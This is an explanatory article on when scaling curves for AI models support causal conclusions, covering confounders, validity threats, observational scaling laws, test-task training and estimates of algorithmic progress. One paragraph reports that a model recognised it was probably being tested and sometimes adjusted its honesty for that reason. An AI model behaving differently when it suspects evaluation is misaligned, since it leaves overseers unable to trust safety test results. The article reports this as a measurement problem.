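# When AI scaling curves support causal conclusions

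## What a scaling plot shows and what a causal reading adds

A scaling curve plots AI models' scores against the amount of some input, such as the computation used to train them. When the curve is regular enough, researchers fit a formula to it, called a scaling law, and use it to predict the scores of models not yet built. Developers use these predictions to decide how large a model to train next and how much data to train it on. People outside the labs read the same plots as evidence of what more computing power will bring.

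Most of these readings are causal. They attribute the rise in the curve to the input, much as a doctor attributes the rise in a dose-response curve to the drug. But a curve can rise for other reasons. Larger models tend to be newer, with better data and methods, and a reader who looks only at the horizontal axis will attribute the whole rise to compute.

### Inputs, scores and the power law

Three inputs are common on the horizontal axis. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Reasoning tokens are the word fragments in a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer. Training steps are the successive updates to the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

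Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a model released that April, has all three. For pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the FLOP that different designs need to reach the same performance. For reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, Meta plotted success rates against training steps and reported log-linear growth, meaning that multiplying the steps by a given factor added roughly the same number of points each time. For the reasoning-token plot, Meta trained the model with a penalty on thinking time. On tests such as the mathematics competition AIME, the model first improved by reasoning at greater length, then compressed its reasoning, then lengthened it again and improved further. The token count in that plot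 resulted from training, as the score did, and nobody set it directly.

The vertical axis shows either a capability score or a safety score. A capability score measures what a model can do. Examples are the share of benchmark questions it answers correctly and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (lower is better). A safety score measures how a model behaves, for example how often it refuses to help with a chemical weapon or deceives someone in a staged test.

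The usual scaling law is a power law, *f*(*x*) = *ax*^(−*k*), in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 of them used such a law to quantify their results. The best-known example comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls with efficiently allocated compute at an exponent *k* of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 becomes 2.67. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. The law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a large part of its appeal is that a straight line is easy to extend.

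### Forecasting, intervention and attribution

How useful a scaling curve is depends on the question. A forecast estimates what the next model will score if developers carry on as before. Predicting the effect of an intervention means estimating what would happen if one input changed and nothing else did. Attribution means identifying what caused a past gain. People often use the same plot for all three, sometimes within a paragraph, but only forecasting is possible without causal assumptions.

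Statisticians have long made these distinctions. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) separates description and prediction from counterfactual prediction, which concerns how things would be "if the world had been different", and classes causal inference as the latter. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a similar three-level hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) argues that no amount of passive observation alone can settle a question about doing. His example is a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Old sales records may include times when the price was high, but it was high for some reason, and customers were responding to the conditions at the time as well as to the price.

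A forecast can be accurate without identifying a cause. The medical paper *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking. An insurer could use the stains to estimate risk quite well, but cleaning the fingers would not reduce anyone's risk. Similarly, a forecaster who knows only that bigger models have scored higher can predict the next big model's score without knowing why, provided that whatever else has changed with size continues to change with it.

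Even a forecast that makes no causal claim can fail, because the curve may bend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two shapes to scores from reinforcement learning, a straight line against the logarithm of compute and an S-shaped curve that levels off towards a ceiling. Both matched the observations well within the range used for fitting, but they diverged beyond it, and which one predicted better varied by training run and benchmark. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a scaling law can be projected, and only 13 of the 51 papers they examined had trained any model above two billion parameters.

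In most sciences, it is harder to find what caused an outcome than to measure the effect of an intervention. The economics working paper *Why ask Why?* says that standard methods handle the "effects of causes" well, but argues that we generally cannot define the "causes of effects", meaning the causes of a particular outcome. It still considers the search for causes useful for checking models and generating hypotheses. Pearl is less pessimistic about defining these causes but points out the practical problem that a doctor who has given a patient a drug cannot go back and watch the same patient go without it. AI research has an advantage over medicine here, because the obstacle is mainly the cost of training. A laboratory that kept its code and data can retrain last year's model with one component removed or reverted (an ablation), and the result will differ from the original only because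 of that component and some random variation.

### Confounders and the do-operator

The causal questions depend on the idea of an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other causal processes alone. In its example of a gas grill, the knob and the igniter normally determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. A cook who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match intervenes on the flame. The meat now responds to the new flame, but the gas level stays where the knob set it. Similarly, a randomised drug trial uses a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, which overrides the usual influence of education and health insurance.

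Pearl's notation for this is do(*x*). P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of a score *y* among models that happen to have the input *x*. P(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* if somebody sets the input to *x* and holds the rest fixed. The two probabilities differ when there is a confounder, something that affects both the input and the score, so that they are correlated even where neither causes the other. For example, stained fingers are correlated with cancer because smoking causes both.

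An invented example shows what this does to a scaling curve. Suppose that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score 40 per cent on a benchmark and models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP score 60 per cent, so the plot rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that all the larger models are newer and have better training data, and that the better data raises scores by 12 points at either level of compute. The full set of possibilities is as follows.

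| Invented scores | Old data | Better data |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 | 52 (nobody has built this model) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 48 (nobody has built this model) | 60 |

Tenfold compute alone adds 8 points. The slope of 20 is still a good forecast as long as laboratories keep improving their data at the same pace as they add compute, but it misleads anyone who uses it to decide how much compute to buy or allow. A laboratory that buys ten times the compute and keeps its old data will score 48, not the 60 it expected. A government that caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and expects scores to stay at 40 will see them rise to 52 as data improves.

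The textbook remedy is adjustment. An analyst compares models of different sizes within each group that shares the same data, then averages the differences over the groups. Pearl writes this as a sum, P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z*), taken over the values of the confounder *z*. The analyst must know *z*, but developers often keep their data mixtures secret. There must also be no other confounder, which the analyst cannot verify from the observations alone. Finally, every group must contain models at each level of compute. In the table, each data column has only one real model, so there is nothing to compare. Statistical techniques cannot supply the missing 48, so someone would have to train that model to get it.

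### The treatment effect of a change

A paper from June 2026 puts the matter in a form made for AI training. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, start from the training recipe, which is everything developers control in training a model: architecture, data, optimiser, schedule, size, even the random seeds. A treatment is a change to that recipe. Its effect is the difference in expected score between the recipe with the change and the same recipe without it:

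E[*y*(change) | recipe] − E[*y*(no change) | recipe]

Here *y* is the score, and E is the average over the randomness that remains when a laboratory repeats a training run. The formula implies an ideal experiment in which the laboratory trains many models with the change and many without it, then subtracts one average score from the other.

The words "the same recipe" matter as much as the subtraction, because one change can have different effects in different recipes. In the invented example, if better data still added 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 5 at 10²⁴, the model with little compute and better data would score 45 instead of 52. Tenfold compute would then add 8 points for a laboratory with old data and 15 for one with better data, so compute would have no single effect. Of the 20 points gained between the old model and the new one, compute would account for 8 if it were added first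 and 15 if it were added second. A statement such as "40 per cent of the progress came from compute" therefore has no definite meaning unless its author says which order, or which average of the orders, was used.

Compute raises a further difficulty because a laboratory has no single control for it. Kaplan and colleagues estimate training compute as *C* ≈ 6*NBS*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *B* the batch size (how much text goes into each update) and *S* the number of steps, so a laboratory can multiply *C* by ten in many ways. Under the allocation that Kaplan and colleagues found best, the model grows by a factor of about 5.4, the batch by 1.7 and the steps by only 1.07. If the whole increase went into more steps for a model of unchanged size, their equations imply a smaller gain, since the part of the loss that comes from limited size would not shrink. The best allocation is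 also in dispute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind changed the learning-rate schedule and several other details of the set-up, and concluded that model size and data should grow about equally. The intervention do(ten times the compute) is therefore well defined only together with what König and colleagues call a scaling recipe, a rule for how everything else in the training changes with size.

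The other two axes, training steps and reasoning tokens, have the same problem. In an ordinary training run, the learning rate changes with the step number. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs raised the rate for 3,000 steps and then lowered it gradually to zero, so a model at a late step has had more training and also has a lower learning rate. With reasoning tokens, the model largely determines how many it produces. If hard questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, difficulty is a confounder, and long traces will look harmful whether or not they are. Experimenters can avoid this by setting the length themselves, for instance with budget forcing, which cuts the trace off at a limit or adds "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop.

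### Four kinds of validity

Hardly anyone can afford to run the ideal experiment at the scale of the largest models, so researchers use cheaper substitutes. König and colleagues judge these substitutes by four kinds of validity borrowed from the social sciences.

Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable given the number of models, questions and samples. On a 30-question benchmark, a model that gets 18 right scores 60 per cent, with a standard error of about nine points, so a single comparison could not distinguish the 8-point effect of compute in the invented example from noise. The number of models is often small as well. Among the surveyed papers that gave a figure, Li and colleagues found that most fitted their laws to fewer than 50 data points, and some to as few as four.

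An estimate has internal validity if it reflects a real causal effect in the setting studied. The 20-point slope in the example can be statistically sound, based on hundreds of models, and still lack internal validity. König and colleagues describe recent models that have a new architecture and better scores. The architecture may have contributed nothing to the improvement, because calendar time is a confounder: newer models tend to have both new architectures and better-targeted training data.

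External validity means that a real effect also holds at another scale or for another recipe. The best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so a rate tuned on a small model in a flawless experiment may be harmful for a large one. König and colleagues point out that announcing a "scaling law" usually means claiming external validity. In their reading of the literature, that claim holds up well for loss after pretraining, but much less reliably for other scores or when the mix of training data changes.

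An experiment has construct validity when it changes and measures the things its claim is about. For example, to learn whether a model leaks private text from its pretraining data, privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model on such text, going over it several times, and then try to extract it. But pretraining commonly passes over a document once, and the model tends to forget what it saw early on. The fine-tuning experiment measures the effect of a different treatment, so it overestimates the leak.

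König and colleagues limit this last category to problems introduced by a substitute measure, and set aside whether the original score was a good measure. For safety scores, that question is too important to leave out. Meta reported that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found in Muse Spark the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised it was probably being tested, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly for that reason. Meta's own follow-up found initial evidence that this awareness may affect behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests. A rising honesty score could therefore mean that models are becoming more honest or that they are getting better at recognising tests, and controlling for confounders in the training data would not distinguish the two.

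### What the affordable designs give up

König and colleagues review the common substitutes for the full-scale experiment and conclude that each threatens at least one kind of validity.

| Substitute | What it saves | Validity most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models with a scaled-down recipe | Training at full size | External |
| A cheaper change or a cheaper score, such as fine-tuning in place of pretraining | Retraining, or part of the testing | Construct |
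| Comparison of models that others have published | All new training | Internal; statistical and external validity also need care |
| Comparison of parts within a single training run | Repeated runs | Internal; the other risks depend on the design |

They sum this up as "no free lunch", which is a reasoned classification based on cases from the literature, not a theorem. A small experiment may give exactly the right answer for a large model, but it cannot show that the answer is right. For a team whose question concerns models of one billion parameters, training a few of those is the ideal experiment and involves no trade-off. A study of published models that also uses a stand-in for their undisclosed data has the weaknesses of both methods. But separate studies with different weaknesses lend each other some support when they agree, and König and colleagues recommend running several in parallel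 where resources allow.

Predicting what ten times more compute would do for the next generation of models is a causal extrapolation, so it requires both internal and external validity. The measured slope has to equal the effect of compute in the models studied, and that effect has to carry over to the next generation. Comparisons of published models reach the relevant scale but tend to lack internal validity, for example by showing a gain of 20 points when compute contributed only 8. Controlled experiments on small models tend to lack external validity. They may establish beyond doubt that compute adds 8 points for a small model that scores 40 per cent, but a large model that already scores 95 per cent can gain at most 5.

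A scaling law can relax the second requirement a little. The effect can change size as models grow, as long as the formula captures the change. Small models alone cannot confirm that it does, however many there are and however closely they fit the formula. Confirming it requires training a larger model and comparing the result with the formula's prediction.

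## Comparing published models of different sizes

Hundreds of AI models are public. Their training compute spans several orders of magnitude, and leaderboards list their scores on the same tests, so researchers can study scale without training anything. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method for combining such models into one curve, which the paper calls an observational scaling law.

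### Building an observational scaling law

Ruan and colleagues started with the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. Base models have gone through pretraining but no later tuning. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The models came from 21 families. A family is a set of models with largely the same training recipe and different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

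They then compressed the table with principal component analysis, which replaces the eight scores with a few weighted sums, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation among models as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. Three components captured about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80 per cent. They interpreted the first component as general capability because every benchmark has a positive weight in it.

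The next step is to relate component scores to training compute by fitting a straight line, *S* = *a* + *b* log *C*, to each model family separately, where *S* is a model's component score and *C* is its training compute. The level *a* and the slope *b* differ between families. For the first component, R² was above 0.9, meaning that compute accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation within a family. The slopes ranged from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for Meta's OPT models to 0.58 for CodeLlama.

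Finally, the components predict another score, such as a model's success rate on agent tasks. The prediction follows an S-shaped curve because a success rate must be between 0 and 1. The curve has the same weights for every model family, so it can be fitted to models from many families.

The method also gives a common unit for comparing families. On the fitted lines for the first component, a model from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 0.34. A Llama 2 model would need about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the same score, so Qwen 1.5 appears to use compute 2.6 times as efficiently.

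This approach takes little compute, since Ruan and colleagues found that evaluating 10 to 20 well-chosen models is enough to reproduce their main results. A large collection of models also fills in the gaps between the three to five sizes that a single family usually offers, and abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly turned out to follow a steep but smooth curve. The predictions were also accurate for stronger models left out of the fit. For example, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

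The GPT-4 forecast is impressive, but it does not test any claim about compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, and the forecast did not require it, because that step predicts another score from benchmark scores. It shows that a model's results on different tests are correlated. Only the lines fitted within each model family involve compute. They are the method's best causal evidence, since a single developer trained all the models in each family with a similar recipe, but many are fitted to only a handful of models, including Llama 2's perfect fit to three points.

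### Training on the test task

An efficiency gap of 2.6 between two laboratories may reflect how they chose their pretraining data rather than a difference in skill. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposed this explanation for such gaps. A developer may mix question-and-answer exercises into the pretraining data, or try several data mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark results. Neither practice requires leaked test questions, and the researchers consider both acceptable. But both raise a model's score at a given level of compute, and outsiders who cannot see the data cannot adjust for them in the standard way.

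The researchers dealt with this by giving every model the same practice. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and split them into older and newer groups at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such methods. At equal compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, and the gap disappeared on both tests. On MMLU, it stayed closed when they repeated the fine-tuning with learning rates chosen to favour the newer models.

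When the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models, the copies gained a lead much like that of the newer models, and further fine-tuning both groups removed it. Changing the question format could also create or remove the lead. On ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators normally check which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no lead in that format. When the researchers instead listed the answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, a lead of roughly the MMLU size appeared. The newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared when the lettered options were removed, which suggests that much of what looked like greater knowledge was skill at multiple-choice questions.

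The fine-tuning is an intervention, do(*T* = *t*), that sets the amount of test-task training *T* to the same level for all models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 points on GSM8K were due to differences in *T*, leaving about zero for everything else. The GSM8K remainder has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real advantage for the newer models of up to about six points. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the benefit of test-task training saturates. If a model that had already trained on the test task during pretraining still benefited from more, fine-tuning would not have put all the models on the same level.

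The correction worked less well on some harder tests. It removed the gap on the science questions of GPQA and the reasoning problems of MuSR, but only 19 per cent of it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 33 per cent on the most difficult problems of the MATH benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice material was a poor match for MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options, because most of their questions had four. When they cut the test to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. This gives their explanation some support, but real improvements in the newer models could explain part of the gap that the correction left.

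Fine-tuning also reduced the differences between model families. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5, whose developers put instruction data into pretraining, outscored Llama 2 at equal compute. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were pretrained on a dataset with little instruction data, scored no better than chance at any size. After fine-tuning, all three families followed similar curves. Much of Qwen 1.5's 2.6-fold efficiency may therefore come from the instruction data in its pretraining.

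The same experiments bear on emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability at a certain scale. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near chance until about 10²² FLOP and then climbed. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, the climb began at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one-seventeenth as much compute. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 63 per cent. The threshold therefore depended on how much the models had been trained on the task, rather than being a fixed amount of compute needed to do it. Anyone who had used the original threshold to decide which models were too small to consider would have set the limit too high.

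König and colleagues call this design powerful but object that it changes the question from how pretraining affects capability to how well a model adapts to the test through fine-tuning. Two models could adapt equally well even though one was much more useful beforehand. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that people rarely use base models without adapting them first. Their MMLU result without lettered options is also hard to dismiss on these grounds, because the gap vanished without any fine-tuning. They have no such check for GSM8K, so the objection stands there.

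Whether an analyst should remove the effect of test-task training when estimating the effect of compute depends on why that training varies. If newer models have both more compute and more test-task training because developers' habits changed, test-task training is a confounder and the analyst should remove its effect. But larger datasets may also contain more test-like material simply because they are larger, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, test-task training is one of the ways compute raises scores, and removing its effect would understate the benefit of a larger training run. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters but used similar compute. This is some evidence for using compute to summarise scale.

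### Size and capability

The main component of an observational scaling law may also be largely a proxy for model size, as Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Principal component analysis identifies whatever varies most. In a collection of models with under one billion to over a hundred billion parameters, that is likely to be size and everything correlated with it. Kearns finds the same fault in latent factor models, which psychologists developed to infer traits such as intelligence from sets of test results.

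Kearns tested this on 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the subtasks shared, and size explained about 47 per cent of the variation in that factor. The proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, explicitly includes size as an influence on several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It also gives each subtask its own measurement error term to account for quirks such as confusing instructions.

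Kearns held out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted them to the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the held-out subtask and predicted the highest 20 per cent. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an observational scaling law and 3.56 for size alone. It did better than the observational law on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and a single subtask, Temporal sequences, accounted for about 70 per cent of it. The structured model also replaced the dominant factor with two of similar weight. A version that left size out and only rescaled the scores to fit an S-shaped curve did the same, so the rescaling probably caused the change.

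Kearns's diagnosis of the problem is more convincing than the proposed remedy, the structured model. A component that mixes size with capability can still predict well, just as stained fingers predict lung cancer without causing it. But the link between that component and compute should not be cited as a discovery about capability. The method chose the component for varying as much as possible in a sample that spans many sizes, so some link was almost guaranteed. A similar ambiguity affects safety benchmarks whose scores rise with general capability. Still, size alone predicted the hidden subtasks far worse than either method, so the components contain a good deal of information besides size. Kearns does not claim that the structured model supports causal inference.

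### What pooling hides

Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own slope. Many analyses use a single slope, since most families contain few models and pooling them makes the estimate more precise. König and colleagues warn that the pooled slope averages over effects that may differ between recipes. The twelve slopes that Ruan and colleagues plotted for the first component average about 0.29 per tenfold increase in compute. Llama 2's slope is 0.52 and OPT's is 0.13, so the average is a poor guide for the developers of either family.

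Fitting one line to several model families can also lead us to mistake the effect of a different recipe for an effect of compute. The fitted value is −0.25 for a Pythia model trained with 10²² FLOP and 0.64 for a Llama 2 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A line through those two points rises by about 0.45 per tenfold increase in compute, but Pythia's own slope is 0.17. A hundred times the compute would therefore raise Pythia only to 0.09 if its trend continued, and the rest of the increase to 0.64 comes from switching to Llama 2's recipe.

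Some of these differences may reflect the range of compute each family covers. No Pythia model used more than about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and in that range models that haven't been fine-tuned still score near chance on tests like MMLU. A family scoring near chance will have a shallow slope whatever its training recipe. The similar curves after fine-tuning also support this explanation.

A tenfold increase in compute can mean different changes in different model families. According to the list by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the three Llama 2 models were all trained on two trillion tokens, so their compute differs only because their size does. In Qwen 1.5, the models up to 4 billion parameters were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion, so size and data grew together. An analyst could estimate a separate effect for each way of increasing compute,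 but that takes more models per family than most developers release.

### Dividing the credit between compute, time and developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate some of these influences statistically. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro. Their regression converts each score *y* to log-odds, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), and explains it as a sum:

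log-odds = constant + *b* log *C* + period effect + developer effect + remainder

There are three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect is a fixed amount added for each of ten large developers and for groups of smaller ones. Multiplying compute by ten added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 40 to about 60 per cent. The researchers then expressed the other effects in units of compute, so that an effect of size *e* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*e*/0.79).

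In these units, progress shared by the whole field amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. Developer effects ranged from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 60.5 for Microsoft, relative to small developers. Models from the same developer also differed, by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. But the compute of the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. They infer that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

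That inference is about what would happen under different levels of compute, so it needs the causal reading, which requires strong assumptions. The regression assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds for every developer in every period, so better methods can raise the curve but not make it steeper. Compute's share of a gain can depend on whether compute or better data is added first, and the regression avoids this problem only by assuming that the two do not interact.

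The regression also assumes that there is no further confounder. Developers might, for example, reserve their best data and most careful tuning for their largest models, and the benefit would then be wrongly attributed to compute. This would also distort the other estimates, because the calculation divides every other effect by the compute coefficient. If half of the 0.79 coefficient were actually due to better data, compute's share of frontier performance would fall by about half, and the factor for shared progress would rise from 7.5 to 7.5², or about 56.

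The developer and period effects are just as hard to interpret. Each developer's effect is held constant over the two and a half years, so any improvement specific to one company during that time ends up in the remainder. Training on the test task can contribute to both effects, and experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that it explains at least part of the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues also count the use of teacher models, whose output helps to train other models, as developer-specific technology. Microsoft's Phi models were trained on synthetic data, but Phi's compute total excludes the compute used to generate those data, so some of Microsoft's 60-fold efficiency may reflect computation done by others.

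Even the values on the horizontal axis are uncertain for frontier models, because developers of proprietary models routinely keep parameter counts secret. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, ranked lower in efficiency among OpenAI's models than Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, ranked among Meta's. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute could also produce this result.

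Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores among all 809 models and about 45 per cent among the major developers' models. These shares depend on how widely compute varies in each sample as well as on how strongly it affects scores. If all 809 models had used the same amount of compute, it would have explained none of the variation, however strong its effect.

### Estimating what is attainable

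Many published models perform poorly for reasons unrelated to compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated how high scores can go, rather than average scores. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models do not exceed after post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these estimates and called it a capability boundary. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83 per cent on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on the hardest MATH problems.

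They preferred this boundary to the single best score because of outliers such as a Llama 3.2 1B derivative with "Benchmaxx" in its name, which scored 83 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. The next-best model built on the same base scored 36 per cent.

To test whether the boundaries hold for newer models, Zhang and colleagues divided leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a boundary in each of the first three and checked it against models from the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of newer models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This is a loose standard because only 2 per cent of models should lie above the boundary, so a two-point error can mean twice as many as intended, or none. The average error over all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line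 that ignored compute.

A longer test used 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. Nearly all the best new scores stayed below the old boundaries, and the main exceptions were in mathematics. A boundary that was too high would also have passed this test, but together the checks are evidence against one form of confounding. If newer recipes had been raising the attainable score at fixed compute on those four benchmarks, the boundaries should have risen over time, and they barely moved. The checks cannot rule out a confounder tied to compute itself, such as better data at the laboratories that can afford the largest runs. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that compute is the only driver, and they accept that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary.

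In a separate statistical model based on size and release date, the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems for a 13-billion-parameter language model rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. Some of this rise may come from compute, because training a model of fixed size on more text uses more compute. But when Zhang and colleagues plotted MATH scores against compute, the attainable score at a given level of compute also rose. Among later releases, the gains were mainly at high compute, with little improvement at lower levels. Newer methods seem to have helped most at high compute, an interaction that a regression with the same compute coefficient for every period cannot represent.

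## Trends by release date

Zhang and colleagues found that newer models reach higher MATH scores with the same compute. A release date cannot itself improve a model, so something else must have changed over those years. Laboratories adopted better architectures and optimisers, cleaned up their training data, expanded post-training and put more work into popular benchmarks. They also bought far more compute. The slope of scores against release date combines the effects of all these changes.

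Some researchers try to divide such a trend into its causes, usually by estimating how much compute contributed and attributing the rest to algorithmic progress. Others extend the trend into the future, which takes fewer assumptions unless they want to predict what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

### Separating compute from algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known attempt at the division. It collects results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. About 231 of these had all the data the analysis needed: publication date, number of parameters *N*, number of training tokens *D*, and loss *L* on one of three standard text datasets.

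They began with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which one part of the loss shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the dataset grows. They then let both parts shrink with the calendar year *Y* as well, counted from a reference year *Y*₀:

*L* = (*A*/*N*^α) · e^(−α_year(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B*/*D*^β) · e^(−β_year(*Y* − *Y*₀))

In this augmented scaling law, a later year has the same effect as a larger model and a larger dataset. Data efficiency grows at the rate β_year/β. Ho and colleagues estimated β_year at 0.036 and β at 0.040, which gives a logarithmic growth rate of 0.9 a year, so a training token became about 2.5 times (e^0.9) as effective each year. The same calculation for parameters gives a rate of only 0.06 a year. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two rates add up to 0.96, and the compute needed for a given loss halves in just under nine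 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

The result does not depend much on the exact formula. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A cruder method, finding later models that matched an older one with less compute, gave 6 to 15 months, depending on the older model.

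By the central estimate, extended over 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress was worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, and attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to compute. They are cautious about the 22,000 figure because no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. In their formula, progress also raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but some methods, such as the transformer architecture, help large models more. Versions of the formula with exponents that changed over time fitted the data nearly as well.

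"Algorithms" here includes better data, which the method cannot distinguish from better use of the same data, but excludes post-training. The estimates of α_year and β_year are each too noisy to distinguish from zero. Only their combined effect is reasonably well determined, so the data do not show whether laboratories learned to get more out of parameters or out of text.

A more serious problem, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers have tended to introduce new algorithms and larger scale at the same time. A regression can separate two causes only to the extent that they vary independently. Here it relies mostly on variation among models from the same year, some of which had much more data than others. How it divides credit between algorithms and scale therefore depends on why some laboratories used more data than their contemporaries.

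### When laboratories choose their data

Parker Whitfill, an economics researcher at MIT, concentrates on that choice in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Whitfill points out that the augmented scaling law assumes every laboratory has the same algorithms in any given year. This is hard to believe. Mertens and colleagues, for instance, estimated large differences in efficiency between developers, although their method had problems of its own. Whitfill therefore adds a term ε for how much better or worse a laboratory's algorithms are than that year's trend.

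To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill considers only the data term. A laboratory with algorithms of quality ε gets as much from *D* tokens as an average one would from e^ε · *D*, so the loss is

*L* = *B*/(e^ε · *D*)^β · e^(−β_year(*Y* − *Y*₀))

and taking logarithms gives

ln *L* = ln *B* − β ln *D* − β_year(*Y* − *Y*₀) − βε

An analyst can observe the loss, the dataset size and the year, but not ε. Leaving ε out is harmless if it is unrelated to *D*. But laboratories decide how much data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, for example in small trial runs, so ε and *D* are probably related.

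Suppose laboratories with better algorithms also gather more data. Their losses are low for both reasons, but an analyst who observes only the data attributes the whole reduction to it. The estimate of β is then too high, and since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, estimated progress is too low. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, both errors reverse. Whitfill proves this sign rule under three mild conditions: datasets have grown over time, data and algorithms both reduce loss, and the correlation between data and algorithm quality is not too negative.

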